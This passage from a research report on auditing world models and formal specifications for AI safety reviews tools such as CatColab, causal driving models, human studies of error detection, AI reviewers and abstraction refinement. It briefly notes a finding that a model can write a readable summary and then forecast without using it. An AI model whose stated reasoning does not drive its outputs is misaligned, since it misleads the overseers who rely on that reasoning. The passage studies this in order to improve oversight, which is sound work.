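| Petri net | Places, the tokens in them, and events that move tokens | Differences between tokens in the same place |

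*Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) mathematically defines the main system-dynamics diagrams and the relations between them. These relations matter to an auditor who is shown a simple diagram and needs to know which details of a fuller one it omits.

A stock-and-flow model of the mopped floor could have two stocks, the dry area D and the wet area W. Mopping moves area from D to W, and drying moves it back. Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) added "mass-action" equations for diagrams of this type. In the simplest case, each flow is proportional to the stock it drains:

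dD/dt = −m·D + k·W

dW/dt = m·D − k·W

The right-hand sides add to zero, so the total area never changes. This follows from the form of the diagram, since each flow adds to one stock exactly what it takes from the other. The wet share settles at m/(m + k), which is 25% when m is 0.1 per hour and k is 0.3. That puts the robot well over its limit, as in the original mopping example.

The diagram shows mopping as an arrow into the wet stock, so the mop's effect is hard to overlook. The floor has only two boxes, so readers can also see that the model treats damp and soaked areas alike and doesn't record where the wet patches are.

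For Petri nets, CatColab can also check whether certain states are reachable. Each event uses up tokens in some places and puts tokens in others. A small net for the robot could have four events:

- **Mop:** a dry floor and a waiting robot become a wet floor and a waiting robot.
- **Dry:** a wet floor becomes a dry floor.
- **Start:** a waiting robot becomes a delivering robot.
- **Finish:** a delivering robot becomes a waiting robot.

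Suppose the net starts with one dry floor and one waiting robot. The auditor asks whether "wet floor" and "delivering robot" can hold together. They can, because the robot can mop and then start a delivery. If the designer makes "start" require a dry floor, the dangerous state becomes unreachable.

That result depends on what else the net contains. With two robots, one can start a delivery while the floor is dry, and the other can then mop, so the floor gets wet during the delivery. With one robot and a leaking roof, the floor can also get wet during a delivery, but the check will not find this unless somebody adds the leak as an event, because the check is exhaustive only over the states and events in the net.

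CatColab also lets users build a model from smaller ones. The Topos Institute's example uses the predator–prey diagram twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass. The user specifies that the prey in the first copy and the predator in the second are the same variable, "Rabbit". The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) introduced a view that shows which variables the components share.

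The view of shared variables could expose a serious type of error. Suppose one component describes mopping, another describes driving, and each has a variable called "floor". If nobody connects the two variables, the mop wets one floor and the robot drives on another. Each component could pass an audit on its own, and a search for "floor" would find the variable in both, but the view would show that the link is missing.

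As of late November, the newest version announced on the Topos Institute's blog was CatColab 0.6, released on 1 June 2026. By then users could combine models of every type that CatColab supports, view and simulate systems of polynomial equations, and step back through a model's editing history. A connection to more powerful simulation software existed only as a proof of concept, and support for agent-based models was still planned. The release posts for versions 0.4 and 0.6 describe features but include no test of whether those features help people find more errors. CatColab covers a useful part of what ARIA wants, but it is still far from a common language for probabilistic safety proofs.

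### Letting a language model propose the constraints

Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, an essay from the CatColab project, considers how people should write formal models with language models. A "frame" is the set of concepts and rules that software enforces on a formal model. The essay argues for strict frames, because a language model tends to take the easiest route and gradually erodes a project's structure. But people avoid strict tools that don't let them express what they need, so the frame must also be easy to change.

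The worked example uses a public data set on US airline itineraries. It has three tables: "tickets" for whole itineraries, "markets" for each direction of travel, and "coupons" for single flights. A return trip with one change each way has one ticket, two markets and four coupons. Each coupon refers to a market and a ticket, and each market refers to a ticket.

The user starts with a loose frame, in which a language model turns every other column into plain text. The user then tightens it in steps:

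1. **Add a rule.** A coupon's ticket must be the same as its market's ticket. Software checks this against every row. If it holds, the coupon's own ticket column is redundant and can become a formula.
2. **Ask for more rules.** The language model suggests constraints, for example that every ticket has at least one market. Many of its suggestions match the data, but some do not.
3. **Set the types.** A distance becomes a number. A column of zeros and ones becomes yes or no, if that is what it means.
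4. **Change the variables.** The original tables repeat the city, state and country of each airport. The language model makes "airport" an entity of its own, and a person inspects the new structure.

This is a promising way to expose hidden assumptions. The language model generates suggestions, a reliable program checks them, and the result is a short rule that a person can read. The essay contrasts this approach with a future in which people talk to language models in ordinary words and never look inside the formal model. Its author thinks that future would weaken human capability.

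The case concerns stored records, so it bears on variables and granularity but not on causes. Passing the check also shows only that a rule fits the data. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings all come from before it had a mop. A language model could propose the rule "if the floor is wet, it has rained", and every row would fit it. Once the rule is part of the frame, nobody can enter a floor that is wet from mopping. But the error is written down where an auditor can object to it, and the first mopped floor would trigger an alarm, whereas the merged model would have accepted that floor without warning.

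### Causal equations for a driving hazard

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a design specifically for safety engineers. It combines symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a structural causal model, a type of structural equation model. The model describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including the state of the system itself. In examples from automated driving, they use the model to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements.

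A simplified version of Zou's visibility example shows how this could work. Let V be visibility in metres, and suppose the car's sensors can detect an obstacle at up to 80 metres. The detection distance is

D = min(V, 80)

If the car travels at v metres per second, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

S = v + v²/12

The constraint is S ≤ D. At 20 m/s, the car needs about 53 metres to stop, so it is safe in clear weather. To study fog, an engineer sets V to 30 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The car now violates the constraint, and solving v + v²/12 = 30 gives a new required maximum speed of about 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h.

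A reader can answer all three inspection questions from this model. The variables are in the equations, and the arrows run from visibility to detection and from speed to stopping distance. The merging is a little harder to see. Because the braking rate is a constant, the model treats wet and dry roads as the same. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 38 metres to stop from the new maximum speed, and the requirement is unsafe. An engineer who knows about wet roads can find this problem by checking the braking rate.

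Zou and colleagues also argue for writing such a model because the perception system, simulator, runtime monitor and written safety case may currently each rest on different assumptions about uncertainty or operating limits. A shared causal model would let engineers compare these assumptions in one place. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with existing hazard analyses would be.

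### Putting names on latent variables

These designs ask people or language models to write the state space explicitly. Another approach keeps a trained network but organises its latent state around quantities that people already understand. Jordan Peper, Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, recommend the following:

- **Organise the latent state by physical role.** For the delivery robot, one block of numbers could hold its position and speed, another the state of the floor, and a third the appearance of the scene.
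- **Make each block respond to the right changes.** Repainting the walls should leave the floor block unchanged, while moving the robot should change its position block by a matching amount.
- **Combine different kinds of supervision.** Some recordings may have exact measurements, and others only a range or a physical rule.
- **Divide the predicted output into parts.** A verifier could then work on the part that matters to the specification.

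They tested each principle on two benchmarks. The approach makes the auditor's search for variables much easier, but somebody has to choose the physical quantities before training. A label on a block doesn't prove that the block contains only that quantity, or that forecasts use it, so an auditor still needs the probes and latent interventions that researchers apply to ordinary networks.

Probabilistic programs avoid that problem because the named variables do the calculating. Lionel Wong and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, had language models translate English into programs of this kind, and separate software drew the conclusions. The delivery robot needs only two lines:

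wet ~ Bernoulli(0.05)

overshoot ~ Bernoulli(0.2 if wet, otherwise 0.001)

In this notation, each variable is true with the probability in brackets. The program distinguishes observing an event from causing it. Seeing the robot overshoot raises the probability of a wet floor from 5% to 91%, but forcing it to overshoot leaves that probability at 5%, because overshooting does not wet the floor. An auditor can run both queries and check the answers against common sense. The program is also short enough that a reader can easily see that the mop is missing from the first line, which would have to change to include it.

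Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The latent variables would be statements in natural language, such as "the floor was wet at noon".

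This would let an auditor ask about a variable without first finding it inside a network. But ordinary sentences are vague, and "wet" could mean anything from a few drops to a flood. The system must also use the probability attached to a sentence when making its other predictions. Gao and colleagues' experiments with text models show that a model can write a readable summary and then forecast without using it. A useful test would change the probability of "the floor was wet" and check whether the forecast stopping distance also changed.

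### People as a set of possible behaviours

Critics object that when an environment includes people, no readable model of their behaviour can be accurate. A person's next action depends on memories, habits, moods and other people, and a model short enough to read has to omit most of that. A large trained network might predict better, but nobody can read it.

In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues propose the approach described earlier, which is to replace the forecast with a set of possible actions and prove the system safe for all of them. The set can be short and readable even though the reasons behind each choice are not. Like any sound abstraction, this is cautious, so it may fail to prove the safety of a system that is in fact safe.

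Suppose the delivery robot passes people standing along a corridor. On one pass in a thousand, somebody steps in front of it, and at full speed the robot hits them one time in ten. The risk is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per pass. If the limit is 0.001, the verifier can approve full speed when the model has accurate probabilities. If the model lists "steps out" as a possible action without a probability, the verifier must assume the worst case, in which somebody always steps out, and the risk becomes 0.1, a hundred times the limit.

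The robot therefore has to slow down near people. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs one metre to stop from 2 m/s. If a person could step out 25 centimetres ahead, it can go no faster than 1 m/s, even if it reacts instantly. In a 100-metre corridor with people along half its length, each trip then takes 75 seconds instead of 50, to guard against something that happens on one pass in a thousand.

A hospital might accept this, but the drawbacks increase quickly as the set grows. If the set includes people walking into a stationary robot, no behaviour of the robot can rule out a collision. Ammann suggests specifications that limit harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Such a specification would help here, because the collision would have happened anyway.

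Engineers can also shrink the set, but they then risk leaving something out again, as Uber's software in Tempe left out jaywalking pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time.

Ammann's substrate is meant to support a middle way, in which engineers state limits on probabilities. If they can justify the claim that people step out on at most 1% of passes, the risk at full speed is at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the robot just meets its limit without slowing down. This claim is far weaker than an accurate forecast, and anyone can read it. But it needs evidence, and it may stop being true if people become careless around familiar robots.

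The method also becomes less useful over longer periods, because the set of possible behaviours grows. Someone who moves at up to 2 m/s can be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 20 metres after ten, an area a hundred times as large. Sets of behaviours therefore suit short physical encounters, such as a robot passing a person. For a question like how a town will respond to an AI system's advice over a year, a realistic set would include so many behaviours that a verifier could certify very little.

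## Studies of how well people find errors in formal models

A readable model helps only if its readers notice what is wrong with it. Code world models, CatColab's diagrams and the auditing tools that ARIA hopes for all depend on this, but researchers have rarely tested whether readers do. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

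### Robot rules that readers wrongly approved

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test using signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must be true and when. For example, the formula G[0,30](d > 1) requires the distance d to stay above 1 from time 0 to time 30.

The study's 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag. Blue agents had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each case showed a map and a specification for blue's plans, written as a formula, indented English text, or a decision tree. Participants decided whether every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plans meet it but lose.

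Average accuracy was 45%, while random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. Participants preferred the English text but were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the main problem. Participants familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

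People also tended to make the more dangerous error, which is to accept a faulty specification. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but mostly wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A specification that allows losses is too permissive, for instance because it requires blue to reach the flag but not to bring it home, so the result is some evidence about how well people notice omissions. People may do even worse when auditing a factory model, because the participants had just read the complete rules of the game, and nobody can give an auditor a complete list of what matters in a factory.

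Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve accuracy by making people construct examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications each, this time only as valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. Answering "valid" required three paths that met the specification and won, and answering "invalid" required one that met it and lost. Software told one of these groups whether each path met the specification. The table leaves out people who gave up.

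| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and confidence did not differ significantly either. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but drawing paths roughly doubled the time for no clear benefit. (The higher scores than in the 2023 study don't show progress, since participants had two answers to choose from instead of three.)

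Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. Correct paths could also mislead. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that met it. This makes sense, because three winning paths show only that blue can win, not that it always will. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to lose, which is much closer to what a verifier does. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such edge cases and show them to people, but they did not test this.

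### Programmers and AI-written assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar bias among 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the output. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience made no measurable difference.

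At these rates, human review is a weak filter. If 20% of a language model's assertions were wrong, reviewers would correctly approve 0.8 × 0.74 = 59% of all assertions and wrongly approve 0.2 × 0.51 = 10%. About 15% of the approved assertions would still be wrong, and reviewers would reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

Even two reviewers would probably miss some errors, because almost everyone overlooks them. Only 10% of participants caught the error in an assertion about a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The assertion looked plausible but failed when a list contained duplicates. At that rate, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two independent reviewers would catch the error.

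Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English, and the rest had none. People did not do significantly better with accurate comments than with no comment. When a comment left out part of the assertion, they were less accurate than with an accurate comment and more confident than with no comment. AI-written summaries of a world model could mislead auditors in the same way, since a summary has to leave things out.

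Participants also rated how fully each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that the assertion could detect, so participants had only a slight sense of what the assertions left out.

In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five of the functions. They did well when they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause. For example, one function had to check that all its inputs were integers, and a participant quickly noticed that the assertion lacked this condition. In the main experiment, 75% of participants had rejected the same assertion. A missing item is much easier to notice if a separate text lists it, so an auditor of the delivery robot's model would benefit from a list of hazards that somebody wrote without looking at the model.

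### A visible formula that ignored bedrooms

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. One version of the formula used two variables, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

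People who saw the two-variable formula were best at anticipating its predictions. But when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, they corrected the mistake less than participants who could not see the formula. The second experiment, which used prices closer to the US median, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to information overload, meaning that people who were studying the formula paid less attention to the apartment. Their third and fourth experiments support this explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among participants who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms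 and bathrooms.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing an omitted variable in a transparent model. The two-variable formula had no term for bedrooms, although the number of bedrooms was on the screen. The eight-variable formula included bedrooms but only added up each variable's separate contribution, so it could not represent the ratio either. The number of variables had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistake. However, the experiments measured people's price estimates and did not require them to say what the formula lacked.

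The third experiment suggests that auditors could benefit from writing down the variables they expect before they open the model, which takes little effort. The warning in the fourth experiment is harder to copy. Software can flag unusual inputs automatically, but only in quantities that somebody records, so it can't flag wetness if the robot has no wetness sensor.

### Missing branches

Older research on fault trees tested more directly whether people notice omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree for a car that won't start, with branches such as the fuel system, the ignition system and "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one missing several main branches. Both groups estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch.

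Suppose that readers of the full tree put 40 breakdowns in the branches that the shorter tree lacks and 8 in "all other problems". Readers of the shorter tree who noticed the gap should then put about 48 in "all other problems". But people in the study were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also report that the missing probability does not fully move to "all other problems". If a world model covers its gaps with an "other causes" term, people will probably set that term too low.

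People also miss things when asked to list what matters. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), three people with computer science backgrounds looked at images and instructions for editing the text in them, and listed everything that had to stay consistent. On average they named 67% of the items on a reference list, and the best of them missed about 30%, although everything they needed was visible in the image. The task is far from auditing a world model, but the result suggests that one careful person's list of variables will have gaps.

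### Simulated runs and plain questions

An auditor can watch a model run instead of reading it. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) reports a study in which 33 volunteers at the US Naval Research Laboratory specified goals for a robot, and some of them could see the resulting plan. The volunteers who could see it produced plans that were significantly better on one measure, the amount of human effort required. But only 14 of the 33 produced correct or nearly correct plans, eight with the display and six without it.

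*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes having people label example runs as acceptable or not and answer questions in ordinary language. Software works out the specification from their responses, so they never read the formula. The approach has not yet been studied with human users.

Both aids are less useful when the model is missing a variable. A simulated run of the merged robot model can only show a robot on "floor", and a verifier's counterexample can only contain states that the model has, so neither will show a wet floor to an auditor who has not thought of one. They are better suited to finding wrong rules, such as one that lets a fingertip move while its arm stays still. Recordings of the real system can reveal the missing variable if they include wet days.

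A fault may be easy to repair once a person has found it. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a system in which people use plain language to point out faults in AI-written planning models, such as a missing effect, and a language model makes the corrections. Helping people find the faults is outside the paper's scope.

### AI reviewers

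In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw AI-written critiques, which pointed out missing information as well as inaccuracies. In a more recent experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students inspected written requirements for two video games, using ChatGPT for only one of them. Their detection scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, and they saved no time. Students who started with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions.

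This is weak evidence against today's systems because the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped, the students were novices, and the ChatGPT versions dated from May 2025. It also provides little evidence about omissions, because the nine kinds of fault the students looked for, such as ambiguous wording and contradictory numbers, did not include missing requirements.

AI reviewers working alone have improved. In an experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether planning models contained errors of meaning and was right 55% of the time, close to chance. For *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 of its own specifications. It accepted 310 of the 336 that passed the benchmark's tests, but also 49 of the 191 that failed, so it missed about a quarter of the faulty ones. Its review would still be useful, because keeping only the specifications it accepted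 would cut the faulty share from 36% to about 14%.

To make the reviewer more independent, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and Henniger, 2026) has one language model translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare the two texts. Because the translator hasn't seen the requirement, it cannot use it to fill in a condition missing from the statement. For the robot, the translation might read "the average risk of overshooting is below 2%", which a reviewer could compare with an owner's requirement about every day. But if the owner never mentioned wet floors, both texts will omit them and the comparison will not reveal the omission.

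False alarms become a bigger problem as the formal statements improve. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used two AI judges to check whether mathematical statements written in the proof language Lean matched their English originals. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in about 80% of the rejected statements from one AI agent. For two other systems, a further AI review found real errors in only 4 of 54 rejections. Zhang and colleagues think these systems made fewer errors while the judges made as many as before. People who check such warnings could soon learn to ignore them. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) sensibly concludes that language models can pick out suspicious specifications for people to check but should not make the final decision.

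Reviewers also need a correct standard to compare a model against, and the one they have may be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an AI audit that flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications in a benchmark. Most of the problems involved quirks of the Lean language or misreadings of the task, and only four specifications lacked a clause for an edge case. Omissions may be more common than this suggests, because the auditor could only find those that the task description or its tests revealed.

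### An experiment on omitted variables

None of these studies measures whether people notice that a world model lacks a state variable, and Djaffal and colleagues have not yet run their human annotation. Some recent studies, such as *SpecSyn* (2026) with 17 students and *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) with 10, had readers rate the quality of AI-written specifications but didn't measure error detection. Readers can rate a specification highly when they have missed a fault in it.

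People probably tend to approve faulty world models too, since they did so with both robot rules and program assertions, but the exact accuracy figures do not carry over. The robot specifications had 17 to 97 symbols, and each assertion was a single statement, while a world model may have thousands of variables. Participants also knew they were looking for faults, and faults were common, but they had little time and no stake in the system. An engineer who has worked in a warehouse for years might immediately notice that a model leaves out wet floors, and none of these studies tested that kind of expertise.

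A direct test could use the delivery robot:

1. **Prepare matched versions.** One version of the model is complete and puts the overshoot risk with mopping at about 0.05. Another lacks the variable for wetness, which lowers the calculated risk to 0.011. Another keeps the variable but gives the overshoot risk on a wet floor as 0.041 instead of 0.2, which also lowers the calculated risk to 0.011. Further versions could merge damp floors with dry ones or remove the link from the mop to the floor.
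2. **Ask an open question.** Each reader gets one version and lists anything wrong or missing, then decides whether to approve the model and states a confidence level. A question about wetness would give the answer away.
3. **Count false alarms.** Readers of the complete model answer the same questions, because somebody who objects to everything will also find every omission.
4. **Vary the help.** Some readers get a description of the site that mentions wet floors, and others get one that does not. The researchers could also compare warehouse staff with programmers, and simulated runs with AI reviewers.

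The missing variable and the wrong number distort the risk equally, so a difference in detection could not come from one error being more serious. If each reader judged one model, the experiment would need about 93 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 50% and 70%. Each group would be about the size of the assertion study, so the experiment is quite feasible.

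## Studies that compare several state spaces for one system

Comparing several world models of the same system makes a missing variable easier to notice than reading one model alone, because if two models give different answers to a question, the answer must depend on something they treat differently.

### Asking three robot models the same questions

An auditor can turn this into a procedure:

1. Write the safety questions in ordinary words before opening any model.
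2. Build or collect models that differ in their variables, granularity or causal links.
3. Put every question to every model. Record the answer, or record that the model cannot express the question.
4. Where the answers diverge, change one difference at a time until they match.
5. Find out from the real system which version is right, or act on the more cautious answer until somebody does.

Here is the third step for the delivery robot, with its limit of 0.02:

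| Question | Merged model | Interval model | Wet/dry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the average risk over a year below the limit, without mopping? | Yes (0.01095) | Unproved (0.001 to 0.2) | Yes (0.01095) |
| Is the risk below the limit every day? | Cannot express it | Unproved (up to 0.2) | No (0.2 on wet days) |
| Is the average below the limit if mopping leaves the floor wet for a quarter of runs? | Yes (0.01095) | Unproved (0.001 to 0.2) | No (0.05075) |

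The merged model and the wet/dry model give contradictory answers to the mopping question. Unlike the merged model, the wet/dry model has a variable for the floor and a link from the mop to that variable. To separate the effects of these two additions, the auditor builds a fourth model with the variable but no link. It gives 0.01095, the same as the merged model, so the link causes the difference. For the daily question, adding the variable alone changes the answer.

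The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of models. An owner who asked only about the yearly average without mopping would get the same answer from the merged and wet/dry models. If nobody who wrote the models had thought of oil leaks, the models would not disagree on any question about leaks.

### Letting data choose between models

Bayesian model comparison scores rival models by how well they predicted the data. For a model M and data D,

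P(M | D) ∝ P(M) · P(D | M)

P(M) is the credence in the model before seeing the data, and P(D | M) is the probability of the data under the model. If the model has unknown constants, P(D | M) is an average over their plausible values.

The comparison is valid only if every model predicts the same observations. Suppose the wet/dry model must predict a log of floor readings as well as overshoots, while the merged model predicts only overshoots. For 100 days, 5 of them wet, the readings multiply the wet/dry model's score, but not the merged model's, by 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵, or about 2 in a billion. Summing the wet/dry model's probabilities over the possible floor conditions fixes this, because both models then predict only overshoots. The predictions must also have the same resolution. A model that predicts stopping distance to the centimetre gives each outcome roughly a tenth of the probability that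 an equally good model gives to a ten-centimetre band.

Even a valid comparison can favour a model that omits a rare hazard. Consider a "dry-only" model, which puts the risk at 0.001 on every run, and a month of recordings without a single overshoot. With ten runs a day, the dry-only model gives each clean day a probability of 0.990. The wet/dry model gives it 0.946, because it reserves some probability for bad days. Over thirty clean days, the data favour the dry-only model by

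(0.990 / 0.946)³⁰ ≈ 3.9

If the two models started out equally probable, the dry-only model now has a probability of about 80% and the correct wet/dry model about 20%. Thirty days in a row are dry about 21% of the time, so this result isn't unusual. Two overshoots in one day would shift the odds by a factor of about 340 in favour of the wet/dry model, but only after the robot has made those errors.

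An auditor should therefore require the specification to hold in every model with more than, say, 1% credence, which is safer than keeping only the highest-scoring model. The wet/dry model still has 20% credence, so the daily limit fails under this rule. Interval models need separate treatment because they have no single score. For example, the robot's interval model allows any probability from 0.107 to 0.990 for a clean day.

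These calculations also sharpen the test that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for their Level 2, which checks whether a learned distribution over models gives enough credence to models written by scientists. Dalrymple and colleagues want to learn that distribution by Bayesian induction, but they acknowledge that the exact calculation is usually intractable, so developers would have to approximate it, for example with a neural network trained to sample theories in proportion to their credence.

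Judging whether a model has "enough credence" requires a benchmark, which an auditor can calculate in a small case. After the thirty clean days, the correct credence for the wet/dry model is about 20%, assuming only these two candidates. If the learned distribution gives it 0.01%, the approximation or the initial credences are wrong. Adding a simulated day with two overshoots should raise the credence from about 20% to about 99%. The auditor must also add up the credence of programs that differ only in wording, because a generator may spread its credence over thousands of versions of the same model.

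### Splitting a state when a proof fails

Software can build a series of models on its own and compare each with a more detailed one. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided abstraction refinement in 2000. It starts from a coarse model that is a sound abstraction and adds detail only where a proof fails:

1. The verifier checks the specification on the coarse model. If it holds there, it also holds in the detailed model, and the method stops.
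2. If it fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is a run of the coarse model that breaks the specification.
3. The software replays that run in the detailed model. If the run can happen there, the system is unsafe.
4. If it cannot, the counterexample is spurious. The run entered some merged state as one detailed situation and left it as another. The software splits that state to keep the two apart and returns to step 1.

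Suppose the delivery robot gets a new rule to wait whenever the floor is wet. The interval model has only one floor state, so it cannot apply the rule, and the verifier reports a delivery with an overshoot risk of 0.2 as a counterexample. In the detailed model, deliveries start only on dry floors, where the risk is 0.001. The counterexample combines permission to deliver, which requires a dry floor, with the risk of a wet one. After the software splits the floor state into wet and dry, the robot passes verification.

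In a probabilistic model, a counterexample is often a set of runs whose combined probability is too high. In 2010 Mark Kattenbelt and colleagues published a version for MDPs that instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of an outcome and uses the gap between them to decide which abstract states to split.

The log of splits may be the most useful output for an auditor, since it lists distinctions that the software needed for the proof. But the method requires a detailed model for the replay, and it can't fix a coarse model that was unsound from the start. For example, the merged robot model passes the check on its average risk at step 1, so nothing triggers a split.

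### Merging states by what matters to one property

In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) start from the detailed model and ask which facts about a state determine whether a given property holds. Their running example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid.

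The software first solves the full model to find each state's chance of satisfying the property, and collects the states where that chance is high (or low). It then searches for causes, which are minimal sets of conditions on the variables that guarantee a state is in that collection. One cause, for example, is having a charged battery and being at the charging station. The software groups states that satisfy the same causes. No cause of running out of battery includes whether the passenger is on board, so the coarse model drops that variable.

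Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of assigning probabilities to the groups. Averaging gives a model like the merged robot model, and taking the lowest and highest values gives one like the interval model. The third method is a stochastic game in which an imaginary opponent picks one of the detailed states in the group, and the agent then acts. The game usually gives tighter bounds than the interval model, because the interval model can combine the worst value for one action on a wet floor with the worst value for another action on a dry floor.

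The interval and game models provably always bracket the true probability, but averaging has no such guarantee. In one counterexample, the true maximum probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Averaging gives 0.5 under one grouping and 1 under another.

The experiments used standard verification benchmarks, including grid worlds and network protocols. With the game method, the different ways of forming groups gave these results:

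| How the software merged states | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropped variables that appear in no cause | No reduction in 38% of benchmarks |
| Used causes from one collection of states | Under 20% of the states left on 13 of 14 benchmarks |
| Used causes from six successive collections | Tight bounds on 10 of 14 and good policies on 5 of 14 |

The 38% figure shows the risk of auditing only a list of variables. Every variable in those benchmarks mattered somewhere, so any reduction had to come from merging values within variables. Intervals were often useless, with bounds from 0 to 1 on about half of the benchmarks. Averaging produced reasonable policies in about 35 of 44 cases, which helps explain its appeal to people who plan with models, but a verifier cannot tell from the averaged model which cases have bad policies.

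Collections of states with good prospects also led to better abstractions than collections with bad prospects, which is a drawback for safety work. The method does not yet save computation, because it has to solve the full model first, and some searches for causes ran for more than twelve hours without finishing. Reusing causes from a small version of a model kept the abstractions of larger versions small, but the resulting policies were sometimes the worst possible. At present the method is more useful for explaining a solvable model than for shrinking an intractable one. An auditor could compare the method's list of causes with an engineer's list and investigate any differences.

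### Epidemic models side by side

Scientists often have several models of one system but no detailed model that they all accept. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation was comparing epidemic models by forecast accuracy. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* that verbal summaries and simulated outcomes are not enough to compare the models' structure precisely. They work on AlgebraicJulia, a set of software libraries that represent a model's structure as data.

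Halter, Patterson and colleagues (2020) give a small example using two Petri nets in *Compositional Scientific Computing with Catlab and SemanticModels*. The SIR model has places for susceptible, infected and recovered people, and the SIRD model adds a place for the dead. The software builds each net from an infection part and a recovery part. The infection parts are identical, but the SIRD model's recovery part has an extra event for the death of an infected person.

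The equations show why outcomes alone can miss this. With infection rate α, recovery rate β and death rate γ, the number of infected people changes as follows:

SIR: dI/dt = αSI − βI

SIRD: dI/dt = αSI − βI − γI

Suppose the SIR model has a recovery rate β of 0.1 per day, while the SIRD model has β = 0.099 and a death rate γ of 0.001. Both models then predict the same number of infections every day, so infection data cannot distinguish them. But the SIR model's "recovered" group includes the dead, so the model cannot express a limit on deaths.

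DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded this kind of work through its ASKEM programme. According to the programme page, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling*, current modelling pipelines lose the assumptions and choices made during development. One ASKEM tool, Terarium, displays the structural similarities and differences between two or more models, as its guide *Choosing a Starting Point* explains.

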